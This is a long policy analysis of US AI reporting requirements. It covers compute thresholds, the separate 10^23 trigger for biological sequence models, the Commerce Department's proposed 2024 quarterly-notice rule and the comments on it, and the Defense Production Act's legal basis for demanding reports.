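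The last of these advantages, that compute tracks capability, has weakened most. More compute still produces a better model when the method stays the same. But the link fails over a few years because methods improve, so a developer can stay under a fixed trigger and still release better models each year, without intending to avoid a report.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, predicted this difficulty in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that small models often outperform much larger ones. Regulators who rely on a single fixed number would therefore, in Hooker's view, be falsely confident about which models are dangerous. Hooker preferred a trigger that is adjusted as the field changes, along with an index that combines compute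 with other signs of risk. Cohere built models, so it had an interest in the outcome, but Kaplan's disclosure two years later supports the argument about small models.

The disagreement is partly about what the trigger is supposed to do. Heim and Koessler accept that a first filter will miss some models. But misses mattered more under the 2023 order than they would with a later check, because no other provision required developers to report models below the trigger.

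Changing the number cannot fix this, because more and more ordinary models will pass 10^26 as hardware gets cheaper, while better methods will let a growing number of capable models stay below it. The first trend is a reason to raise the trigger and the second a reason to lower it. A trigger of 10^25 would have caught more of the Claude models of 2026, along with many models no better than GPT-4.

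How serious the misses are depends on which models develop dangerous abilities first. backslashN saw the Claude figures as very bad news for plans to verify international AI agreements by monitoring compute. Nesov answered that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. If they appear first in the largest models, a 10^26 trigger still gives the government early notice and some time to prepare before better methods allow smaller training runs to produce the same abilities. Based on the evidence from Anthropic, that period could be short, perhaps a year or so.

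### Other possible triggers

California's 2025 law on frontier models also uses 10^26. When the California Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple that question is to answer, and whether anyone besides the developer can verify the answer. Compute does well on all three criteria. Each of the alternatives is better than compute at catching the right models or companies, but worse on at least one of these criteria.

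The simplest alternative is a moving compute trigger. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at the time of release, so its cutoff rises as models grow. A trigger defined this way keeps the number of reports manageable, but a company planning a training run cannot know whether its model will make the top ten, because its rivals keep their figures secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new compute threshold each year. A moving trigger would still miss efficient models, as the fixed one does.

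A trigger based on abilities would address the government's concern directly, by requiring a developer to report if its model could, for instance, find and exploit software flaws at a certain level. But the test can only be run on a trained model, so it can't be used to determine who must report planned training. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, and a company that preferred not to report would have reason to test less thoroughly. A partial remedy would be to require a developer whose last model showed dangerous abilities in testing to report its plans for the next one.

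Pretraining loss is a measure somewhere between compute and ability. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Pachocki proposed the limits as a way to slow development, but a government could also use loss to decide who must report.

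Loss has one clear advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer's methods improve even if compute stays the same. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage of training, but warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In particular, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which has contributed a great deal to recent progress. It would also be harder for an outsider to check than compute, since measuring it requires access to the model at an intermediate stage.

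Other proposals set thresholds based on the company instead of the model. California combines its compute trigger with a revenue test for its heaviest duties, which apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the National Law Review. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would use two spending tests instead of compute: $100 million or more over the previous year, and $5 million or more for one model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

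A spending trigger would have covered Anthropic from 2023 through the third quarter of 2026, however efficient its training became. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about a ninetyfold increase on an annual basis, yet most of the company's new models stayed below 10^26. The money also pays for experiments, reinforcement learning and running the models for customers, most of which is not part of any one model's training compute.

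Spending is easy to check because companies already keep audited accounts, but in extreme cases it is a poor guide to danger. A large company might spend billions running harmless models, while a small team might distill a dangerous one for less than $5 million. A revenue test would also miss a new company that trains very large models on investors' money before it sells anything.

A company trigger also leaves open which activities a covered company must describe. Regulators cannot tell from total spending whether the company is using its machines to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how they divide their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee the agents doing it. A government that received those figures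 would learn about work done between large training runs, which the 10^26 trigger was not designed to detect.

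## Why was the trigger for biological models a thousand times lower?

The order's 10^26 trigger would have missed every model built specifically for DNA or proteins, because these models take far less computation to train than the leading chatbots. The order therefore set a second reporting trigger of 10^23 operations for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data".

### What the models do

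A biological sequence model learns from DNA, RNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and a protein is a chain of about 20 kinds of amino acid. Each unit can be written as a letter, so the sequences can serve as training text. The developer hides some of the letters and trains the model to predict them, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Many biological models use the same underlying design as chatbots.

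Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2024 survey of nearly a hundred such models, lists their main uses as predicting how proteins fold, proposing new proteins such as enzymes, and finding the stretches of DNA that switch genes on and off. Researchers often adapt a model to a new purpose. For example, AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind built to predict protein shapes, became the basis for a model that predicts whether changing one amino acid is likely to cause disease.

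The same abilities raise concern about misuse. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which variants of a virus would escape existing vaccines. Vaccine designers want that forecast, but someone planning an attack might want it too. The center's main worry about chatbots is that they make existing knowledge easier to obtain. It fears that biological models could produce new designs, which could increase the worst harm an attacker could do. The attacker would still need the skill and equipment to make the design in a laboratory.

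### The missing explanation for 10^23

The order gives no reason for the figure, and BIS gave none when it repeated the figure in 2024. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes the lower trigger as giving biological models more oversight than general-purpose ones. A witness told Canada's parliament that a system trained on biological sequences would acquire dangerous abilities with less computing power (openparliament.ca). Neither explains why the trigger was lower by a factor of a thousand in particular.

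Officials most likely chose a round number a little above the leading American models, as they seem to have done with 10^26. In Epoch AI's survey, leading biological models such as Meta's ESM2-15B had taken 10^22 operations or more to train. Over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the trigger.

A well-funded university group can afford a training run of 10^23 operations. It costs about $130,000 at 40 percent utilization and $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 chip, the price Lennart Heim assumed in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). Heim called that price optimistic, and other estimates are several times higher. A run of 10^26 operations costs a thousand times more, so the biological trigger could apply to a much wider range of developers.

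### Models above the trigger

The table compares five prominent models. The figures for the two Evo models come from applying the standard formula for training compute to data from Arc Institute's *Evo* (2024) and *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. The ESM3 figure is based on Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which says that Evo 2 took about twice as much compute as ESM3.

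| Model | Developer | First released or described | Training compute | Relative to 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2-15B | Meta | 2022 | at least 10^22 | below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | BioMap Research and Tsinghua University | 2023 | about 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| Evo | Arc Institute and partners | early 2024 | about 1.3 × 10^22 | about one-eighth |
| ESM3 | EvolutionaryScale | mid-2024 | about 10^24 | about 10 times |
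| Evo 2 | Arc Institute and partners | February 2025 | about 2.2 × 10^24 | about 22 times |

xTrimoPGLM is the only biological model known to have exceeded the trigger when Biden signed the order in October 2023. Its developers had trained it on 768 Nvidia A100 chips between January and June 2023. But the model came from BioMap, a Chinese company, and an American reporting duty would not normally apply to a model trained in China. The trigger therefore covered no known American model at first.

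In 2024, ESM3 passed the reporting trigger for biological models. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, trained it while the order was in force, so the company appears to have owed the government a report. No public record shows whether it filed one. Arc announced Evo 2 a month after Trump revoked the order, but most of the training probably also took place under the order. Training would have taken about a month on the 2,000 H100 chips that Asimov Press describes, and Arc then had to test the model.

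Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that the compute used for biological models was growing eight- to tenfold a year, which would soon have taken many more models past the trigger. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes a later and larger survey, which found that growth had slowed notably after 2021. By 2026 the largest reported runs were still around 10^24. Compute figures exist for only a small share of models, but the evidence suggests that the biological trigger would have produced a manageable number of reports.

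It would also have missed some of the field's most important tools, including AlphaFold, whose developers shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2024. Asimov Press estimates that Evo 2 used about 150 times as much compute as AlphaFold, which implies that AlphaFold took roughly 10^22 operations.

### Mixed training data

The word "primarily" created a gap for models trained on both text and biological data. Meta's Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained on large protein and gene databases using more than 10^23 operations, but most of its training data was text. Epoch AI concluded that it probably fell outside the biological trigger.

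A larger model could be trained on far more biological data and still not have to be reported. Epoch AI counts about seven billion known protein sequences, or roughly 1.4 trillion tokens. A general model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. Its developer could include every known protein without having to report the model, because biology would be a minority of the data and training would use fewer than 10^26 operations.

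*Comment on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, by Encode Justice, a youth organization that campaigns on AI, compares two hypothetical models. The first is trained on 100 units of data, 60 percent of it biological, and the second on 200 units, 40 percent of it biological. The second has seen more biological data (80 units versus 60), but only the first is "primarily" biological if the word means more than half. Encode Justice asked BIS to set either a fixed percentage or a fixed amount of biological data, and acknowledged that an amount would become outdated as methods improved.

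The order also does not state how to measure the share of biological data. Developers often train a model on their best data several times, so the result can depend on whether repeats count. A company could also avoid reporting by adding ordinary text until biological data fell below half. This might double the cost of training, but near the trigger that would mean a few hundred thousand dollars at most.

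### Small models and university laboratories

Many biological models have fewer than the tens of billions of parameters that the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model requires. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) observed that Evo, with seven billion parameters, was too small to meet the definition. The center still thought the definition might cover broad biological design tools, since some can handle many kinds of biological task and the models were growing.

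Evo 2 shows how the definition and the compute trigger could conflict. The main version has 40 billion parameters, which is enough to meet the definition. Arc also trained a seven-billion-parameter version on about 2.4 trillion nucleotides, which works out to almost exactly 10^23 operations. With slightly more training, this version would have exceeded the compute trigger but still been far too small to meet the definition. Most biological models are even smaller, with tens of millions to a few billion parameters.

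If a model had to meet both the definition and the biological trigger, the trigger would have applied to only a handful of models worldwide. Even those might have failed the definition's test of wide applicability, because a model that designs proteins, RNA and DNA is versatile only within biology. This is a further reason to read the reporting duty as independent of the definition.

It was also unclear whether universities had to report. The order required only "companies" to report models, but it required both companies and other organizations to report clusters, so a university could argue that it did not have to report its models. The question matters more in biology than elsewhere in AI. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which covers 1,196 models released since about September 2024, found that universities produce the vast majority of those with public documentation.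 Companies are more prominent among developers of the best-known models, but Arc, which developed Evo 2, is a nonprofit.

In its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS defined "company" to include nonprofit organizations and noted that the term might cover academic institutions and research centers. The proposal left biological models for later, so this definition would not have settled which developers of those models had to report.

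### Published weights

Many developers of biological models publish the weights, which makes part of the required report pointless. The order required companies to report who possessed a model's weights and how the company protected them, but anyone can obtain published weights, so they can no longer be protected.

Advance notice of training would still have been useful, because officials could have tried to persuade a developer to change its plans before it released the weights.

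A report can also become outdated soon after a model is released. Evo's developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, from its training data. Less than a month after its release, a user had trained Evo further on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses. These viruses infect humans but are not known to cause disease, and gene therapists use them to carry genes into cells. The work was legitimate, but it showed how easily a user could add some of what the developers had excluded. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security concluded that a developer's decision to withhold dangerous capabilities from an open model is "far from final".

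Such adaptation is common. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database started from an existing model, and 58 of them used Meta's ESM-2 family. Adapting a model usually takes little compute, so the people doing it would rarely have come near the trigger.

### The separate survey

No public record shows that BIS ever issued the separate survey on biological models that it promised in September 2024.

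The government was still gathering basic advice at the time. On October 4, 2024, the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, asked the public how to assess the risks of chemical and biological models. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of researchers who develop protein-design software, replied that it did not expect scientists to agree on the best way to reduce the risks. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

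BIS probably never sent the survey on biological models. It sends surveys directly to companies, so it could have issued this one without an announcement, but the department publicized its January 2024 survey several times and is not known to have mentioned a biological one after September. The order had told the department to apply the 10^23 trigger in the meantime, so the duty formally existed for almost 15 months. It is not known whether BIS ever used it to question a developer of biological models.

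### Whether compute predicts danger

More compute can improve a biological model. xTrimoPGLM, for example, did better than the smaller ESM2-15B on most of the tests its developers ran. But Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that the availability and quality of data seemed to limit biological models more than compute did, and that compute might matter even less for misuse.

An experiment by ESM3's developers supports this. They compared two versions of the model, one trained with potentially concerning viral proteins and one without, by checking each version's predictions of how mutations would affect viral proteins against laboratory measurements. Excluding the viral data worsened the model's performance on viral proteins without unduly harming its performance on others. A trigger based on compute does not measure this kind of difference.

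The test measured a general skill, not the ability to create a dangerous virus, and direct evidence on dangerous abilities is scarce. *We need more empirical research on biological AI models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that the field lacks basic measurements of what the models can do. Only 2.3 percent of the models in Epoch AI's database report any evaluation related to risk, and about two-thirds of those are general-purpose chatbots, which leaves roughly nine others. With so little testing, nobody can show that 10^23 or any other amount of compute separates safe models from dangerous ones. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned that the most harmful models might be small ones with particularly concerning abilities.

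### Triggers based on data or ability

The center proposed examining a biological model more closely if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer claims that it has an ability of concern
- it learned from highly sensitive biological data
- its training took more than 10^23 operations

The data condition addresses the main weaknesses of a compute trigger. A developer knows before training what data it will use, and the condition would apply to small models and to people who adapt published ones. However, officials would have to define which data is sensitive and find a way to check what data a model was trained on. The center asked the AI Safety Institute to develop tools for this. A data trigger could also reach many small academic groups with little money or staff for compliance.

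Measuring a model's ability directly is riskier in biology than in most fields, because a tester who asks for a dangerous design may get one that nobody had thought of. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security therefore recommends safer substitutes, such as testing whether a model can improve a harmless microbe, and keeping the detailed results confidential. Its first condition relies on developers' own claims, so it requires no testing at the outset.

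Governments could collect many of those claims without requiring reports. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* suggests that governments regularly search the scientific literature for evidence of dangerous abilities. This suits a field in which universities publish most models, but it would miss models that drug companies build for their own use and never describe in public. Officials could learn things about those models from mandatory reports that they would not otherwise learn.

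GovAI also suggests requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Screening would apply no matter which model a customer had used, although software that looks only for similarity to known threats might miss a new design.

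## How would the Commerce Department's 2024 rule have worked?

The rule BIS proposed on September 11, 2024 would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they passed a trigger or planned to, without waiting to be chosen for questioning as they were in the January 2024 survey. BIS intended to add the rule to its regulations on industry surveys, as section 702.7 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It took public comments until October 11 but never issued a final version, so no company ever had to file these notices.

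### Who would have had to report

The rule would have applied to any "covered U.S. person". The Federal Register definition covers American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. The order had required only "companies" to report models. Under the proposal, a university or an individual training a general-purpose model above the reporting threshold would clearly have had to notify the department.

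Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is a separate company owned by its parent. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the definition does not mention subsidiaries of American companies and infers that it leaves them out. That inference is wrong for a subsidiary formed in Delaware, which is itself an American organization. But an American developer might have avoided a notice by having an Irish subsidiary conduct the training run.

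### The quarterly notice

The rule would have required a notice for two activities: conducting any AI training run of more than 10^26 operations, and "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a computing cluster above the hardware trigger. Planning to do either within six months would also have required a notice.

BIS settled two questions that the order had left open about how to count operations. A multiply-accumulate step would count as two operations, and owners would have to rate their clusters "without sparsity", so they could not use Nvidia's higher "sparse" ratings. BIS still did not say which numerical precision to use.

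Companies would have had to email notices to BIS by January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, each covering plans for the next six months. Because these periods overlap, a training run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it began. If a company had decided over the summer to start training on March 1, BIS would have been told of the plan on October 15 and again on January 15. Steptoe thought the notice could be fairly general and follow no set format, since companies would provide the details later when they answered BIS's questions.

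BIS did not define what counts as a plan. Mozilla (2024) asked at what point an idea becomes "planned", since a startup might discuss a large training run without the resources to carry it out. A company that reported every such idea would send BIS many notices of runs that never happened, while one that waited until it had signed contracts for the chips might report too late to be useful. The proposal defines "knowledge" but does not use the word in any of its requirements. BIS could have tied the duty to report to an event that leaves a record, such as approving a budget or reserving machines.

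### Questions and deadlines

Each notice would have started an exchange with BIS. All of the deadlines are in calendar days.

| Event | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| BIS sends questions after a notice | Answer within 30 days |
| BIS finds a notice or an answer incomplete | Resubmit within 14 days, as many times as BIS requires |
| BIS asks for clarification of an answer | Reply within 7 days or request an extension |
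| The company has no activity to report in any of the next seven quarters | Affirm this by email on the quarterly date |

BIS gave itself no deadline for sending the questions. The questions had to cover the order's three subjects and one that BIS added, "other information" about safety or national security, but they could also cover other topics. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) described the resulting power to gather information as extremely broad and flexible. Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, also thought the rule would require little of companies beyond an email or two every few months. That is true of the notices, but answering the questions would take more work.

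The seven affirmations would have let BIS distinguish a company that had nothing to report from one that had forgotten to report. A company that sent seven in a row, over 21 months, could then stop until it had a new activity. A company that had never filed a notice did not have to affirm anything. BIS's introduction to the proposal is less careful on this point, stating that covered persons with no activities "would only be required to affirm that fact" each quarter. Read literally, this would have required every American citizen to email BIS quarterly.

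The introduction and the regulation also differ about clusters that a company has already reported. "Coming into possession" of a cluster happens once, so the regulation seems to require nothing further from an owner who simply keeps running it. According to the introduction, a company would have to keep filing for as long as it met the requirements, with a simple notification if nothing had changed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked BIS whether owners had to report the same cluster again. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed that companies only have to affirm that a reported model or cluster was still in operation. BIS could have granted most of this request by moving the promise of a simple notification from the introduction into the regulation.

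### Changes from the order

| | 2023 order | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports models | Companies | Any covered U.S. person |
| What the 10^26 trigger applies to | A model | A training run |
| Network speed within a cluster | More than 100 gigabits per second | More than 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of the cluster's machines | A single data center | No requirement |
| Owners of clusters | Those who acquire, develop or possess one | Those who acquire, develop or come into possession of one |
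| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, looking six months ahead |

BIS dropped the single-data-center requirement, which made it harder to avoid reporting a cluster by spreading its machines over several buildings. The machines still had to be connected by "data center networking," so an owner could have argued that a fiber line between two cities didn't count. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, proposed that BIS go further and keep a registry of all large groups of advanced AI chips in the country. But it proposed using the order's old definition for this registry, including the single-data-center requirement.

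The higher network speed threshold narrowed the rule by exempting clusters with slower connections. BIS did not explain the figure, which lies between the 200-gigabit connections common in clusters of Nvidia's A100 chips and the 400-gigabit connections common with the newer H100. The change probably exempted few real clusters, since an owner would have needed about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second.

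The order required owners to report a cluster's location and total computing power, but the proposed list of topics for BIS's questions omitted clusters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, suggested adding clusters' location, capabilities, use and security as a fifth topic (MIRI, 2024). BIS could have asked about these anyway because its list was open-ended, but owners would have known what records to keep if the rule had listed them.

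The change from models to training runs made it unclear how to add up the stages of training. BIS defined "training or training run" as any process by which a model learns from data, and expressly included fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned to predict text. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on the first stage and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is above the trigger, but neither stage is on its own. The developer would have had to report under the order, which counted the computing power used to train a model, but could have argued under the rule that it had conducted two smaller runs.

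CCIA complained that the definition of training was unclear and asked for a list of exempt activities. It also asked BIS to draw on counting principles proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. BIS could have resolved the largest doubt with a sentence requiring developers to add together all the training of one model.

A company would have had to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations, whatever the model could do, but BIS's listed questions mostly concern dual-use foundation models. A company that trained an enormous model to forecast the weather would have had to file a notice, and could then have answered that it had no dual-use foundation model to describe. Once a company had filed a notice about a large run or a large cluster, BIS could have asked about "any" of its dual-use foundation models, including those trained with less compute. For example, if Anthropic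 had reported a run above 10^26 operations, BIS could also have asked about the Claude models it trained with fewer.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, noted in its *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) that the regulation also omits the order's four areas of red-team testing, which include biological weapons and self-replication. These areas appear only in BIS's introduction. METR proposed restoring them and referring to NIST's draft guidance on misuse.

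METR also found a drafting error. The rule would have required companies to describe measures "to improve performance on these red-team tests". If a test measures how well a model helps someone build a biological weapon, better performance means a more dangerous model. METR suggested replacing "performance" with "safety".

### A run that starts just after a notice

Suppose the rule had been in force and a company filed a notice on October 15 that listed no new training runs. On October 20 it decided to train a model with more than 10^26 operations and began the same day. The rule did not require companies to update a notice between quarterly dates, so the run would first have appeared in the January 15 notice, 87 days after it started. If BIS sent its questions that day and the company took the full 30 days to respond, BIS would have received detailed answers on February 14. If those answers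 were incomplete and the company again used all the time allowed, the process would have taken at least two more weeks.

The training run could have ended on November 18, long before then, because even the smallest reportable cluster needs only about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. The company could have released the model before BIS knew it existed.

The company might even have disputed whether it had to report the run in January, because the regulation required companies to identify activities "planned in the six months following notification" and the run would already have finished. BIS's introduction does cover activities that "occurred during that quarter", but the regulation's text would normally carry more weight.

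The example is a worst case for large runs, because few companies could organize a run of this size in a day. They would first have to obtain the machines and prepare the data. Delays are more likely when a company improves a model it has already trained. MIRI pointed out that such improvements can substantially increase a model's abilities, and possibly its risks, in less time than a large training run takes. Some improvements need little or no additional training, and these would never have required a new notice.

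MIRI generally supported the quarterly schedule but wanted companies to report unplanned runs promptly, for example within one business week. With that deadline, BIS would have heard about the run in the example in late October. MIRI added that requiring prompt notice would remove an incentive to start risky runs just after filing. Chaudhry proposed a one-week deadline for reporting unexpected dangerous abilities. Palisade Research's *Response to DOC proposed AI reporting* proposed a five-day deadline for reporting major improvements with imminent implications for national defense.

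Encode Justice was more concerned about releases. It cited news reports that a leading developer had given its safety team nine days to test a new model, and that after the launch the team judged the model unsafe. Encode Justice calculated that under the proposed schedule, BIS might not have learned of such an incident for two and a half months. It wanted BIS to be able to request information in the two weeks before a public release, and in the two weeks before or after a large training run. Releasing a model did not trigger a report under the rule, so BIS could have known about a model for months without knowing when the public would get it.

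### The cost of reporting more often

The business groups wanted fewer reports. CCIA asked for one or two a year, and 60 days to answer BIS's questions. The Software & Information Industry Association also asked for one or two a year in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), and the Chamber of Commerce asked for only one. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked for reports twice a year and more time to answer questions.

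BIS estimated that the rule would take companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies had to report, which was BIS's highest estimate, each would have spent about 333 hours a year. That is about 83 hours per quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person. With only five companies, each would have spent 1,000 hours a year. BIS did not show how it calculated the total.

All three business groups called the estimate too low. The Chamber gave the most specific reason, saying that a report would need input from the people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand for computing, as well as from the lawyers who advise each of these teams. Two weeks of work does seem too little for all of them to describe a company's training plans, security and test results, even if later reports needed only updates.

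However, the cost of reporting would have been small for any company that could afford to cross the reporting threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), from an advocacy group, called it minimal compared with the cost of developing large models. Even at ten times BIS's estimate, a company would have spent about 3,300 hours a year on reporting, less than two full-time employees would work. Computing for a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $130 million at Heim's optimistic price for chips. This also weakens SIIA's concern about startups, because few companies that can spend that much on one run would lack the staff to report it.

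The trade groups had a stronger argument about the burden on the government. CCIA noted that BIS would have to review large amounts of information quickly, and SIIA warned that too much data could "diminish the value" of the answers. With 15 companies, BIS would have had to read up to 60 sets of answers a year. A questionnaire short enough for officials to read the answers closely would have been more useful than a long one they didn't have time to read.

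Two regular reports a year would have been a reasonable compromise. With the same six-month look-ahead, a run planned well in advance would still have appeared in one notice before it began. MIRI, which wanted strong oversight, objected only to intervals longer than six months. Annual notices would have been much worse, because companies would not have had to announce runs that began in the second half of the reporting year. Reporting less often would have made prompt notice of unplanned runs more important, since BIS might otherwise have waited nearly six months to hear of one. Two reports a year with MIRI's one-week deadline would have meant less paperwork and faster warning than the four BIS proposed.

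### Protecting and sharing the answers

BIS would have collected descriptions of how every leading American developer protected its models, and those descriptions would have been a valuable target for spies. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it.

Business groups and safety researchers agreed that ordinary email was not secure enough. SIIA explained that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a separate email does not help if an intruder can read the whole inbox. It suggested a secure portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency runs for software companies. The Center for AI Policy suggested an encrypted file-sharing platform. METR suggested keeping email but having BIS publish an encryption key, so that only authorized officials could read the messages. The rule specified email only for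 the notices and affirmations, and BIS would have prescribed the format of the detailed answers later. But a rival or a foreign government could learn from even a notice that a company was about to train a very large model.

The business groups also wanted the answers explicitly exempted from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. BIS had already promised to keep the answers confidential under the Defense Production Act.

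Commenters disagreed more about what the government should do with the answers. The law firm Winston & Strawn wrote in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities it might want to restrict from export to China. A company could reasonably worry that its answers would be used against its business. According to Bullock, OpenAI asked BIS to use the answers only to ensure and verify the availability of safe, reliable and effective AI.

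Others wanted BIS to share more information. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggested that BIS could become a clearinghouse that sorts reports and passes on important safety and security information. Mozilla wanted BIS to tell AI developers, including open-source projects, about cyber threats and vulnerabilities it learned of.

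MIRI proposed sorting the information into three tiers by sensitivity. The most tightly protected tier would include secret training methods, the locations of model weights and cybersecurity details. BIS could share a middle tier, such as test results, with specific agencies and trusted partners, and the third tier would hold information that poses little risk if disclosed. The AI Safety Institute, which was better equipped than BIS to interpret the test results, could then see them without also receiving information that could help someone steal the model.

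### What to ask, and whom

According to Bullock, OpenAI wanted BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security. Standard questions would have made it easier to compare companies and to prepare answers. SIIA also wanted some predictability, but asked for room to explain. It pointed out that developers often put some safeguards in the application around a model, so a question about the model alone would miss them. SIIA also requested changes to questions on performance benchmarks, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators, which suggests that the January survey had asked about these topics.

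Chaudhry wanted BIS to ask for the raw data from red-team tests, including results the company had dismissed as anomalies. Companies usually report averages, which can hide a rare but dangerous result. If a model gives useful help with a biological weapon in one attempt out of a hundred, its average score may look reassuring, but a determined attacker can try a hundred times. Chaudhry also wanted to know the testers' expertise and any financial ties to the company, since testers who know little biology may find nothing. Raw data would have added to the volume that worried SIIA. Chaudhry's fallback was to ask for the range and distribution of the results, which would have revealed most of the same problems with much less to read.

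Companies would have supplied all of these answers, including those to follow-up questions, and the proposed rule had no channel for employees to report directly to BIS. IAPS, Palisade Research and Chaudhry each proposed one, which would have allowed an employee who knew that a report was misleading to say so. Palisade also wanted protection from retaliation, or at least anonymity, and suggested that BIS interview employees from several teams every quarter.

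Mozilla raised a different problem, asking what an American programmer would have to report after contributing in their free time to an open-source project that later passed the trigger. The programmer might not know who started the project or what work was planned next. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, added in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) that questions about who owns and possesses the model weights make little sense for a project with many informal contributors and no clear owner.

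The rule covered individuals and did not say who "conducts" a training run when many people contribute to it, so volunteers might have worried that they had to report. This concern was mostly hypothetical at 10^26 operations, because some organization has to pay for the computing, and BIS could have sent its questions to that organization. Still, a sentence assigning the reporting duty to whoever controls the computers would have reassured volunteers without exempting any large developer.

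According to Bullock, none of the leading developers that commented opposed mandatory reporting in principle. But Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, objected to the legal basis, arguing that the Defense Production Act is an emergency statute that BIS should not use this way in ordinary times.

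## Did the Defense Production Act allow the government to demand these reports?

The Defense Production Act (DPA) probably allowed the government to demand these reports, though no court appears to have ruled on the question. Section 705 gives the president broad power to collect information from businesses. Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for national defense, and that the Biden administration was using it to regulate AI.

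### What the Act is for

Congress passed the DPA in September 1950 to help the Truman administration meet the industrial demands of the Korean War. Later presidents have used it to expand missile production and to speed up deliveries of baby formula, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Three of its original seven titles remain.

| Part of the Act | What the president may do | Possible use with an AI developer |
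|---|---|---|
| Title I | Require companies to accept government contracts and fill them first | Make the developer serve a military order before other customers |
| Title III | Offer loans, purchase commitments and other financial help to expand production | Help pay for a secure data center |
| Title VII, section 705 | Obtain information from businesses | Send the 2024 survey or require quarterly reports |
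| Title VII, other sections | Form agreements with industry and block certain corporate transactions | Stop a foreign company from buying the developer |

The Act's definition of "national defense" limits all these powers, but it is broad. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity", along with emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Congress has expanded the definition several times, as Mehra (2025) describes in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. The 1950 version covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994 and critical infrastructure after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

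### What section 705 allows

Section 705 entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The president may require reports, make companies keep records, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. The power applies to "any person" and covers whatever is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to enforce or administer the Act. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added a sentence in 2003 confirming that the power includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

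President Barack Obama delegated this power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department passed it on to BIS. BIS normally uses it to survey defense-related industries, usually after another agency, such as the Defense Department or NASA, asks for an assessment of a particular sector. Most of the questions are standard, but BIS sometimes adds a few to suit the industry or the requesting agency.

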